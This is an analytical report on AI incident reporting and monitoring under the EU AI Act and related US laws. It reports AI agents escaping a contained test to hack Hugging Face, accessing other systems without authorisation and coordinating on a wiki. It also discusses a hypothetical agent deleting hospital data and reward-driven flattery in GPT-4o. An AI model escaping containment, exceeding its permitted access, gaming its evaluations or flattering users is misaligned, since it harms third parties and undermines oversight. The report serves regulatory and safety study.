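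At this point the provider has a complaint like dozens of others, but within days it may have a serious incident to report, with a deadline that depends on what its staff knew and when. The agent is not a high-risk system, so Article 73 doesn't apply. But the provider has signed the Code and its model is in the systemic-risk class, so it must report serious incidents to the AI Office.

### Deciding whether the event qualifies

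Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

- someone's death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

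The law firm DLA Piper (2025) describes many of the terms in this definition as undefined or vague and reports broad criticism from industry. "Indirectly" is probably the hardest. Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI* gives the simple case, in which a person acts on a faulty output and the action causes the harm. The hospital's chain is longer. The agent deleted the tables, the pharmacy had no backup, and the nurse made a mistake calculating by hand. The Act doesn't specify how many links are too many. A provider could ask whether the harm would have happened without the agent's error and whether anyone could have foreseen it, but those tests come from ordinary liability law and an authority doesn't have to accept them.

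The threshold also depends on the outcome. Harm to health or property must be serious, but the text sets no minimum for a breach of fundamental-rights obligations, so a recruitment tool that rejects a single applicant because of her age could qualify.

Another difficulty is that the definition is about systems, while Article 55 puts the reporting duty on providers of models. If a thief copies a model's parameters, no system has malfunctioned. The *Code of Practice* avoids this problem by making the test whether the involvement of the signatory's model led, directly or indirectly, to the harm. It also adds a category that the Act lacks, the "serious cybersecurity breach", such as the theft of parameters or a cyberattack.

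It is unclear how much this category adds. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any other interpretation, and none of the Act's four outcomes mentions cybersecurity. On a strict reading, a break-in that damages nothing and hurts nobody is not a serious incident, and the category only shortens the deadline for attacks that do serious damage. On a looser reading, signatories promised to report serious break-ins even if the Act does not require it. The looser reading fits the example of stolen parameters better, because such a theft may do no visible harm for months.

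Providers have good reason to report doubtful cases. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, points to a recital in the Code under which reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing". The hospital case isn't especially doubtful, because harm that requires intensive care is clearly serious, and the Code requires a report as soon as the provider suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm.

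### The unfinished guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025 on reporting serious incidents involving high-risk systems. The Commission published a draft with a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (European Commission, *AI Act*, 2025). According to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the draft explains what counts as a serious incident, what each party must do and how Article 73 fits with reporting duties in other EU laws. The firm expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026.

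No final version seems to have appeared by mid-October 2026, so it is not yet clear what the Commission changed after the consultation. The delay does little immediate harm, since no system will legally be high-risk before December 2027. In the meantime, providers can use the draft or the guide to serious incidents from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides* introduces the AESIA guide.

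*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the draft guidance for assuming that a single system fails once and causes a single incident. Addressing this criticism would require more than a change of wording. The paper cites pricing algorithms in Germany's fuel market, which reacted to one another until prices rose without any explicit coordination. It is hard to say which of those algorithms malfunctioned, or which provider would have had to report it. The paper calls for the guidance to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can arise from interaction between systems.

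### Starting the clock

The table compares the time limits for a first report. A dash means the law has no special rule for the event, so the general limit applies if the event is reportable.

| | Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Code, Measure 9.3 (models with systemic risk) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General limit | 15 days | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
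| Death | 10 days | 10 days | – | – |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | – | 5 days | – | – |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days | – | – |
| Unlawful act that harms people in several EU countries | 2 days | – | – | – |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | – | – | 24 hours | – |
| Later reports | A complete report if the first was incomplete | Update every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | – | – |

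The state laws cover far fewer events, although they look strict. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" by the same four categories, three of which require actual harm. A provider should take the Illinois deadline from the statute itself, SB 315.

The deadlines in Article 73 are outer limits. The provider must report immediately once it has established a link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The deadline is counted from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. A software firm could therefore lose most of its 15 days while a supermarket that uses its recruitment tool discusses the incident internally, so the firm's contract should require the supermarket to notify it within a day.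 If the fault lies in the model, the laboratory that trained it may have to send the AI Office a separate report, which has its own deadline.

The two-day limit for critical infrastructure is awkward because it applies only to irreversible disruption, and engineers may not know by the second day whether the disruption is irreversible. Article 73(5) addresses this by letting a provider send an incomplete report first and complete it later (artificialintelligenceact.eu).

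For AI in medical devices, such as the triage tool, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations, and the rules on medical devices govern reports of deaths and injuries. If the tool systematically gave older patients lower priority, its provider might have to report the discrimination under Article 73 and any resulting death under the medical-device rules.

Under the Code, the reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved in the incident. In the hospital case, the provider's support staff find the deletion in the command log on 8 March, but they do not yet know that anybody was hurt. The hospital's safety officer phones about the patient on 10 March, and counting 15 days from then gives a deadline of 25 March. An official could argue for 23 March, since the staff knew on 8 March that the files belonged to a hospital pharmacy and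 could have asked about patients. If the patient dies on 12 March and the provider hears the same day, the ten-day limit applies and the report is due on 22 March.

Measure 9.1 requires signatories to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users and downstream providers to report them.

### Preserving evidence before the repair

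The provider will want to fix the agent at once, but doing so can destroy evidence. Under Article 73(6), the provider of a high-risk system must inform the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction applies to investigations. It would be unreasonable to read it as a ban on switching off a dangerous function, because Article 20 requires providers to correct, disable or withdraw a system that breaks the rules.

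The Code contains no such restriction, but a signatory that overwrites the evidence cannot supply what the Code requires in the final report. With software, the conflict is easy to avoid. On 8 March the engineers save a copy of everything that shaped the agent's behaviour on 1 March, including the model's parameters, the standing instructions, the tools and the hospital's settings. They stop the automatic deletion of the relevant logs and ask the hospital to keep its own. That afternoon, they can then turn off the agent's file deletion for every customer. They should also record what they change afterwards and when, because an outside investigator will need to distinguish the agent as it was on 1 March from the repaired version.

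Measure 9.4 requires this documentation to be kept for at least five years from the date of the incident or of the document, whichever is later.

### What the report contains

Measure 9.2 lists nine items, and the first seven belong in the initial report. In the hospital case, the provider could fill them in as follows by 22 March.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| 1. Start and end dates | 1 March (deletion) to 12 March (death) |
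| 2. Harm and victims | One patient died; no other victims known |
| 3. Chain of events | Deletion, missing tables, calculation by hand, wrong dose |
| 4. Model involved | The version released on 22 February |
| 5. Material on the model's involvement | The agent's command log and the hospital's server log |
| 6. The provider's response | Switched off file deletion on 8 March; warned customers on 11 March |
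| 7. Recommendations to the authorities | Ask hospitals that use the agent to check for missing files |
| 8. Root-cause analysis | To follow |
| 9. Related patterns from monitoring, such as near misses | To follow |

If the provider doesn't yet know something, it has to record the gap in the report. The level of detail depends on the severity of the incident. The Commission published a template for incidents with systemic-risk models in November 2025, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the template has no clear field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. The provider should state which it is at the top of the report.

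American officials would learn much less, because the state laws, as Arnold and Llerena describe them, require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary.

After receiving a report under Article 73, the national authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and it must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident concerns fundamental rights, it also informs the public bodies that protect them.

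### Finding the cause

In a root-cause analysis, investigators list every condition that may have contributed to the harm and then test which ones mattered. The signatory has to describe to the AI Office the outputs that led to the incident, the inputs behind them, any other contributing factors, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed.

The engineers in the example rebuild the hospital's task on a copy of the files and run it 200 times in each of four set-ups:

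| Set-up | Runs in which the agent chose to delete the tables |
|---|---|
| February release, as at the hospital | 6 of 200 |
| Previous release | 0 of 200 |
| February release, with clearer instructions from the user | 5 of 200 |
| February release, with the user's approval required | 6 of 200, each waiting for approval |

If the previous release had the same 3 per cent rate, the chance of 200 runs without a deletion would be only about 0.2 per cent. The update is therefore very likely part of the cause. The technician's vague instructions made little difference. The approval step would have given him a chance to stop the deletion, but the hospital had turned it off to save time.

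The engineers still have to find out why the February release deletes files that the earlier one kept, so it would be a mistake to stop at blaming the hospital. Suppose they find in the training records that the last round of training rewarded the agent for leaving folders tidy. That reward is a plausible but unproven explanation. To test it, they could repeat that round without the reward and run the hospital's task again.

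They also search the logs for similar deletions since 22 February and find 28 in two weeks, none of which hurt anybody. These add two a day to the usual ten, which is still far below the alarm threshold of 20, so the problem triggered no alarm even though the monitoring plan worked as written. The 28 cases belong under item 9 of the report.

### Correcting and closing

Restoring the previous release protects other customers, but the provider also has to contact the 28 who have already lost files without noticing and help them recover their data. In the longer term, the provider uses the analysis to change the reward in training, make approval the default for folders that other programs use, and test every future release on a task like the hospital's. The plan also needs a separate indicator, with a lower threshold, for deletions in these folders.

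An incident counts as resolved under the Code when the signatory has taken measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks, so restoring the old version is not enough. If the provider reports on 22 March, its updates are due by 19 April and 17 May. If it resolves the incident on 1 June, the final report is due by 31 July. The Code sets no limit on how long resolution may take, so a slow provider can keep sending updates every four weeks indefinitely.

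The last step is to correct the risk assessment. Hennis points out that after a serious incident or near miss, a signatory may have to reassess its whole safety framework under Measure 1.3, as well as update the Model Report. In the example, the Model Report had treated the approval step as a safeguard against destructive commands. The provider now has to find out how many customers have turned off the approval step and re-estimate the risk using that figure.

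### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI had to deal with these questions in July 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets. Arnold and Llerena recount that OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents ran on two models, the released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased one. OpenAI had switched off the filters that block such activity in its products and had tried to keep the agents off the internet. The agents got online anyway and attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July.

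Hugging Face detected and contained the attack. On 16 July, before it knew who was responsible, it published a disclosure and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. If the Code's five-day limit applied, the initial report was due by 25 July.

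Whether the reporting rules applied is disputed, because the agents were part of an internal test. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development from the Act before a model is on the market, but it does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a contained test and affects real systems. An escape does not fit well under real-world testing, which the Act describes as testing that a provider sets up to collect data. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that, in OpenAI's account, the unreleased model was chiefly responsible.

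The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens this argument. DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* stresses that Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had a duty to report serious incidents that involved it. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, also considers the breach reportable but warns that future ones may not be. The unreleased model may also be legally the same model as Sol, because the Commission's 2025 guidelines count everything a provider develops from one large initial training run as one model. OpenAI would have to disclose how it trained the two before anyone could apply that test.

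The Code's wording supports both sides. Under its definition, post-market monitoring begins when a model is placed on the market, so Measure 3.5 does not require a signatory to monitor a model that is still being tested. But Commitment 9 covers serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", so a signatory may have to report an incident that Measure 3.5 did not require it to look for.

The five-day limit under the Code probably applied to OpenAI, since it had signed the Code, a released model was involved, and Measure 9.3 mentions cyberattacks. The duty under the Act is less certain because the breach fits none of the four outcomes well. Hugging Face is not obviously critical infrastructure, and nobody has shown serious damage to property. The OECD's incident monitor classed the breach as an incident in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), but its entries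 are machine-written and its categories differ from the Act's. The same entry states that the agents stole no customer data. If the unreleased model had been the only one involved, OpenAI could have made a fairly strong argument that European law required no report.

### What OpenAI reported and corrected

OpenAI told the Commission in time on either view. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, confirmed on 23 July that a notification had arrived (Swissinfo, *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*). A week later, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In OpenAI's case, that would mean by 21 July, which would hardly be late even if OpenAI should have recognised its agents from Hugging Face's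 disclosure of 16 July. The Commission has not made public whether the notification contained the seven items of an initial report.

American state law probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident. The only category that could fit covers models that deceive their developer, because the others all require harm. Arnold and Llerena are unsure whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether the test was designed to provoke deception. They think the hardest condition to prove is that the breach demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. They object that officials often need a report before they can tell whether such conditions are met. They think companies should send authorities a short notice early and a fuller account after containing the incident.

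The explanation of the breach changed as investigators learned more. In July, the accepted account was that the agents had wanted the answers to the test. METR investigated independently in August 2026 and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. It also found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Both findings affect the choice of fixes, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the motive METR describes, and checking agents one at a time could miss what hundreds do together.

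The corrections went beyond the test. OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026), another machine-written summary, lists a two-week halt, tighter security and stricter monitoring. In September OpenAI also announced an internal framework for reporting such incidents faster.

These steps did not satisfy the AI Office. In mid-2026 it had clarified that it would use formal powers where technical dialogue with a company proved insufficient, according to a summary in The EU AI Act Newsletter. In October it sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Office had found that the documents the companies disclosed voluntarily were inadequate, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays the original report, Euronews'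 *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The requests cover security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. Since August, companies that give incomplete answers have risked fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Incidents that came to light late

Hugging Face noticed the attack and made it public within three days. In three other cases from 2026, OpenAI's agents caused less visible trouble, and the authorities learned of it much later.

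| Case | When it happened | How it came to light | What the authorities learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | The victim disclosed it on 16 July; OpenAI traced it on 20 July | The Commission confirmed a notification on 23 July |
| German wiki | 11 May–2 July | Outside researchers published it; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September | The Commission confirmed a report on 7 September but not its date |
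| RubyGems | May | Outside researchers published it in September | OpenAI had filed no formal report by 18 September |
| Medicare portal | June | OpenAI knew in August | OpenAI told the US government on 10 September |

The wiki, a dormant German site for software developers, became a noticeboard for agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents. Hennis cannot fit the case into any of the four outcomes in Article 3(49), and suggests that a narrow reading of the definition would have been hard to reconcile with OpenAI's public promise to disclose more. TNW considers the undisclosed filing date the most important detail, because Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" and OpenAI's leadership had known about the wiki for weeks before saying anything publicly.

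According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the researchers say that OpenAI's agents tried to exploit a security flaw on RubyGems, an online software registry. OpenAI says the agents did harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account. Euractiv infers that OpenAI reads the reporting duty narrowly. This inference is weakened because Euractiv counts the wiki case as unreported, although the Commission had confirmed that report eleven days earlier.

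Medicare is the American public health insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Depending on the exact dates, OpenAI told the government 10 to 40 days after it learned that its agents had got into the portal, and 72 to 101 days after they got in. It is unclear whether OpenAI also informed the AI Office. If the Code's five-day limit covered the access, a report first sent to the AI Office on 10 September would have been late. The Code does not require signatories to tell governments outside Europe, and any duty to report under American state law would again depend on whether the access counted as a critical safety incident. If it did, OpenAI met California's 15-day limit only if it discovered the incident on or after 26 August.

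At least a month of the delay passed before OpenAI knew about the incident, and no deadline in Europe or California covers that period. The deadlines start only when the company, or its customer under Article 73, becomes aware of the incident. A company that monitors its agents closely therefore has to report sooner than one that monitors them badly, unless an authority can show that the second company neglected its duty to monitor.

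## Monitoring systems that learn or act after release

In the hospital example, the February release of the coding agent deleted files that the previous release had kept, so even perfect tests of the previous release would have missed the problem. Cases like this support the common claim that monitoring matters more for systems that keep learning or act on their own. If a system changes after it is tested, or takes many steps that nobody checks, the test result becomes a weaker guide to the harm it may do.

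Change after release and autonomy raise separate monitoring problems. A translation tool may change every week without ever acting by itself, and an agent may run thousands of commands a day using a model that stays the same.

### Four kinds of change

| Kind of change | Example for the coding agent | Who knows about it | What the provider can test beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update by the provider | A new round of training makes the agent tidy up folders | The provider, and customers if it tells them | The whole new version |
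| Learning from use | The agent stores a note that one customer likes old scripts deleted | Possibly nobody | The way the agent learns, and the limits on it |
| New tools or memory | A customer connects the agent to its payment system | The customer | The tools it foresees |
| Changed surroundings | Hospitals start using an agent built for hobby programmers | Nobody at first | The uses it can imagine |

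The claim is most convincing for systems that learn from use. A provider can rerun all its tests on a new version before releasing an update, but it can't test in advance how an agent will behave after six months of adapting to its customers.

But the claim is misleading if it suggests that an unchanged system needs little monitoring. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes how Anthropic had its model Claude run a vending machine in the company's offices. The first attempt lost money, but a second, with better models and another agent as "CEO", went much better. When the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Two offices are too few to measure how often such a system fails, but the good result in one did not carry over to the other.

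One company's update can also change the conditions in which another company's system operates. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a European think tank on regulation, describes a hypothetical hospital with four linked AI systems from different companies. The first estimates each patient's risk before an operation. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and uses that estimate to set its alarm's sensitivity. The first company retrains its system, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. Nobody has changed the ward system, but it may now miss patients whose condition is worsening, because its provider tested it with the old risk scores. That provider may not know about the update.

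### When a changed system counts as a new one

Under the AI Act, a high-risk system that undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements. A change after release is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with those requirements or alters its intended purpose. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules lets a company skip repeat tests on aspects that the change did not affect.

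Under the European Commission's *Recital 128*, automatic changes in how a learning system works are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them in the conformity assessment. The provider of the triage tool could therefore let it learn from new patients every night without a new assessment each time. But this exemption covers only changes within the limits that the provider assessed, so a provider that relies on it has to monitor whether the system is still within those limits to keep the original assessment valid.

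It is often hard to tell whether a change is substantial. CERRE imagines a retailer that uses a high-risk tool to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer adds video analysis and starts ranking its own employees for promotion, the modification is probably substantial. Other changes are less clear:

- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies instead of only entry-level ones.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications, which slightly changes the results for some groups.
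- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the settings menu.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the tool with a newer one.

Changing a setting alters no code or training data, but it may affect who gets an interview more than a new model would. CERRE suggests that official guidance list changes that do and do not count, as existing guidance on medical software does. Companies such as Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the series of papers. They would benefit from predictable rules, but the examples are still difficult.

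CERRE also points out that the provider influences whether later changes count as unplanned by deciding how broadly to define the first assessment. If the provider assesses the tool for all jobs and for yearly retraining, few later changes will be unplanned. But the assessment then has to cover more cases, and an authority should ask whether the provider tested them or only mentioned them.

Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, proposes a test for whether a system is still the same one. It must have the same function and the same commitments about how it works (for example, on accuracy, fairness and explanations), and meet those commitments to the same degree. In his example, a provider retrains a triage system overnight on new hospital data for about a month during an outbreak of a respiratory disease. The provider also adds fairness rules and a new kind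 of explanation, while the hospital's engineers make their own changes. Accuracy stays stable, but doctors notice that different patients now get the same explanation, which makes the explanations useless. By Ferrario's test, this is no longer the same system unless the provider planned the changes in advance.

Taken literally, the test is too strict for everyday use, because almost every update changes some measurement slightly. It would need a tolerance for each commitment, such as a fall in accuracy of no more than one percentage point. The example still shows why a provider should monitor more than accuracy, since a provider that tracked only accuracy would have found nothing wrong.

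### Change plans for medical devices

The American rules for medical devices offer a more detailed way to approve changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with a device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without asking the FDA again. The agency's guidance of December 2024 on devices with AI recommends three parts. Here is how the provider of the triage tool might fill them in:

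| Part of the plan | Invented entry for the triage tool |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the tool every three months on new patients from the same hospitals; add no new symptoms or age groups |
| Modification protocol | Test each new version on 5,000 patients whose records the tool has never seen; release it only if it recognises at least 95 per cent of urgent cases, both overall and among patients over 80 |
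| Impact assessment | Retraining may favour large hospitals, which supply most of the data; test each hospital's patients separately |

Under the guidance, the manufacturer should also say whether a change happens automatically and whether every device gets the same change. This matters for learning systems because a tool that adapts to each hospital will soon differ between hospitals. Congress also allowed the FDA to require the manufacturer to notify the agency when a device does not work as intended under the plan.

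The AI Act's exemption rests on the same idea but does not prescribe a test that a new version has to pass. A provider in Europe could use the FDA's three parts to document its planned changes, which would give it definite limits to monitor.

Such a plan suits a product with one task and a clear measure of success. It would be hard to write one for the coding agent, because nobody can list the tasks customers will give it next year or set a pass mark for each. The FDA's approach also requires changes to stay within the device's intended use, but a general-purpose agent has no narrow intended use.

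### When a Model Report needs an update

For models with systemic risk, the *Code of Practice* ties reassessment to the Model Report. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" its justification for accepting the model's risks. The grounds include the events listed in METR's draft, such as new tools or changes in use. More computation per answer can also require an update, as can better evaluation methods, which may show that the original tests were wrong.

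The timing depends on who caused the change. If the signatory deliberately changes the model, it must finish the risk assessment and the updated report before the new version goes on the market. If it discovers a change, for instance through monitoring, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish them. For example, if giving the coding agent a web browser would materially weaken the case for accepting the risks, the provider must update the report before releasing that version. But if customers start to use the agent on hospital servers, the provider can only update the report after it notices this use.

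Measure 7.6 also has a six-month rule. A signatory must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model among its most capable on the market. It may skip this in three cases:

- The model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report.
- The signatory will release a more capable model in less than a month.
- The model counts as similarly safe to, or safer than, one that the signatory has already assessed.

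A signatory has to know that nothing has changed before it can rely on the first exception. If it monitors badly, it may honestly believe that its model is the same and skip a report it should have written.

### Updates that nobody announces

These rules assume that people outside the company can tell which version an assessment describes. *Silent Updates*, published in August 2026, investigated whether they can. It defines a silent update as a change that noticeably affects how a system behaves for users, without public notice linking it to a named version and a date. The definition covers changes to filters, standing instructions and how the software chooses between models.

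The study covered nine companies that sell access to their own models and seven that host models for others. One researcher used public documents and ordinary API access to answer 29 questions, plus four more that applied only to the hosts. The questions included whether customers can choose an exact version that will not change, and whether the company lists changes in behaviour as well as new products. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The nine model companies averaged 16.4 out of 37 points.

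| Company | Points | Share of applicable points |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 23 | 62% |
| Cohere | 22 | 63% |
| Anthropic | 20 | 54% |
| Google | 18 | 49% |
| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek | 15 each | 41% |
| AI21 | 12 | 34% |
| Meta | 8 | 22% |

Cohere ranks second by points but first by percentage, because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The overall ranking matters less than what all the companies lack. Eight of the nine keep a public list of changes, but by the study's scores only three describe changes in how existing versions behave. Seven publish safety measurements, but none lets an outsider verify that the model answering through the API is the one that was evaluated for safety.

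The model behind a fixed name can change. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for ten documented releases over 19 months. The same model can also behave differently depending on which company hosts it. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not have.

The study counted what companies disclose, so it doesn't show how often silent updates happen. A company with a low score may rarely change anything. But six of the nine companies have terms of use that forbid or may discourage independent benchmarking, which makes it harder for outsiders to detect silent updates.

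Better identification is possible. Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each deployment with a code calculated from its contents, so any change produces a new code. Customers still have to trust Replicate to run the files that match the code, but an auditor with access to its servers could check that it does.

*Silent Updates* proposes three triggers to replace vague terms such as "material change". A company would have to re-evaluate a model if its dangerous abilities or its refusals changed beyond a set amount. It would have to update its documents if the model's answers to a large fixed set of questions changed too much. It would also have to disclose any change to components such as filters or standing instructions, even if tests showed no effect. Because companies could tune their models to the fixed questions, *Silent Updates* suggests replacing the questions regularly or letting qualified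 outsiders keep some of them secret.

The triage tool's provider doesn't have to wait for such rules. It can choose a dated version of the model, if one is available, and run the same 500 old patient notes through the tool every night. If the ratings shift when the provider hasn't changed anything, it should ask the model's maker what happened.

### The GPT-4o update

A company can test and announce an update and still miss a fault in it. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with a GPT-4o update that made the model too flattering. It finished releasing the update on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April.

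OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. The company's usual tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway.

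The case supports the claim about learning, although the model did not learn on its own. OpenAI trained it on people's reactions, and people tend to like flattery. Monitoring those reactions would not have revealed the problem, because flattery raised the ratings. A provider that trains a system on one measurement therefore needs to monitor it with another. For example, a chatbot provider could ask reviewers to read a random sample of conversations and count how often the model agrees with a false statement.

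OpenAI could restore the old version for everybody within about a day. It could not undo the advice that people had already followed.

### How quickly monitoring can detect a bad update

If the provider knows which failure to count, it can calculate how long detection will take. For example, an update might raise the coding agent's rate of out-of-scope actions (those the user neither asked for nor allowed) from 1 to 3 per 10,000 tasks. With a sequential test, the provider can stop collecting data and conclude that the rate has risen as soon as the evidence is strong enough, instead of waiting to compare totals at the end of each week.

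The test keeps a running score that compares two explanations, that the rate is still 1 per 10,000 and that it has risen to 3. The score starts at zero when the update goes out. After each checked task, the provider adds the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two explanations give to the result:

- after an out-of-scope action: ln(0.0003 / 0.0001) = ln 3 ≈ +1.10
- after a task without one: ln(0.9997 / 0.9999) ≈ −0.0002

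One out-of-scope action raises the score by about as much as 5,500 clean tasks lower it. The alarm goes off when the score reaches ln 1,000, or about 6.9, which means the results are 1,000 times as probable under the higher rate as under the lower one.

If the rate really has risen to 3 per 10,000, the score gains on average

0.0003 × 1.0986 − 0.9997 × 0.00020004 ≈ 0.00013 per task.

Dividing 6.9 by the unrounded gain gives about 53,000 tasks. They contain about 16 out-of-scope actions on average, compared with about 5 at the old rate. The next table shows how long this takes for an agent that handles 10 million tasks a day, and how many extra out-of-scope actions the update causes in the meantime.

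| What the provider checks | Time to detection | Additional out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|
| Every task | Under 8 minutes | About 11 |
| 0.1 per cent of tasks | About 5 days | About 10,700 |
| Every task, after releasing the update to only 1 per cent of customers | About 13 hours | About 11 |

The case in the last row is slower than the one in the first but no more harmful. The damage depends on the share of affected tasks that the provider checks, and releasing an update gradually lets a small team check a large share of them. The Code's examples of safety measures include expanding access step by step on the basis of post-market monitoring.

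The test would be slower in practice. The coding agent's provider can see only 7 million of the 10 million tasks, so the test would take about 11 minutes if all of those were checked. Errors by the checking program would slow it far more. If the program wrongly flags 1 harmless task in 1,000, the test has to detect a rise from 11 to only 13 flagged tasks per 10,000, which requires about 400,000 tasks. With a sample of 0.1 per cent, that would take 40 days. If staff confirmed each flagged task, the test would regain its original speed.

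How often the test gives a false alarm depends on how the provider uses it. If the provider starts the score at the time of an update and the rate has not changed, the chance of ever reaching the threshold is at most 1 in 1,000. But changes in customers' behaviour have no known starting date, so to catch them the provider runs the test continuously and resets the score to zero whenever it becomes negative. It would then get a false alarm about once in 16 million checked tasks, or about every two days if it checks all the tasks it can see. Raising the threshold to ln 1,000,000 doubles the time to detection but makes false alarms about a thousand times rarer.

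The calculation also shows a weakness in monitoring when systems learn separately for each customer. If 50,000 customers each have an agent with its own memory, the average agent handles 200 tasks a day. If one agent learns a bad habit that triples its monitored rate, detecting the change would take about 267 days, even with every one of its tasks checked. The total for all customers would barely move. Such agents most need monitoring, yet changes in them are the hardest to detect from rates alone. The provider would do better to search the stored notes for dangerous instructions, limit what the agent may store, and clear the memory from time to time.

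### Reports at release and agents in use

Gardhouse and colleagues observe that an AI agent's risk depends on its surroundings, tools and permissions, so many of its effects appear only in a particular workplace and change as the agent takes on new tasks. But the AI Act, in their view, relies largely on reports that companies make before release. They conclude that a report can be accurate when the authorities receive it and still miss the agent's most important effects.

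The paper also considers who would have the missing information. The companies that supply an agent's tools are often neither model providers nor system providers under the Act, so few of its duties apply to them. When agents from several companies interact, no single company can observe the whole interaction. The paper recommends that regulators continuously monitor how agents behave, and that the AI Office or another central body pool the information that companies are already required to collect.

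The argument somewhat understates what the rules require after release. Signatories of the Code must monitor their models, report serious incidents and update the Model Report when use changes materially. Gardhouse and colleagues acknowledge the duty to update, but object that companies can generally fulfil it with periodic reports. That objection is persuasive for a heavily used agent. The coding agent handles about 1.8 billion tasks in six months, and the AI Office may receive only one update about them unless something triggers an earlier report. But the paper is a legal analysis and doesn't measure how much harm such reports miss.

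Agents also make it harder to apply rules that depend on a system's intended purpose. CERRE asks who is responsible if an office agent does something unplanned that would be high-risk in a specialised product. For example, an agent that clears a manager's inbox might rank the job applications it finds there. Under the Act, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it changes an ordinary system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, but in this case nobody decided to change the purpose. Only a record of the agent's actions would show that the question of responsibility had arisen.

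### Limits on what an agent may do

Monitoring is less useful when an agent's actions are fast and irreversible. Suppose the coding agent publishes a customer's secret source code on a public website. This takes a few seconds, and others may copy the code before anyone can remove it. Detecting the leak within eight minutes would protect other customers but not this one. For such actions, what the agent is able to do in the first place matters more than monitoring.

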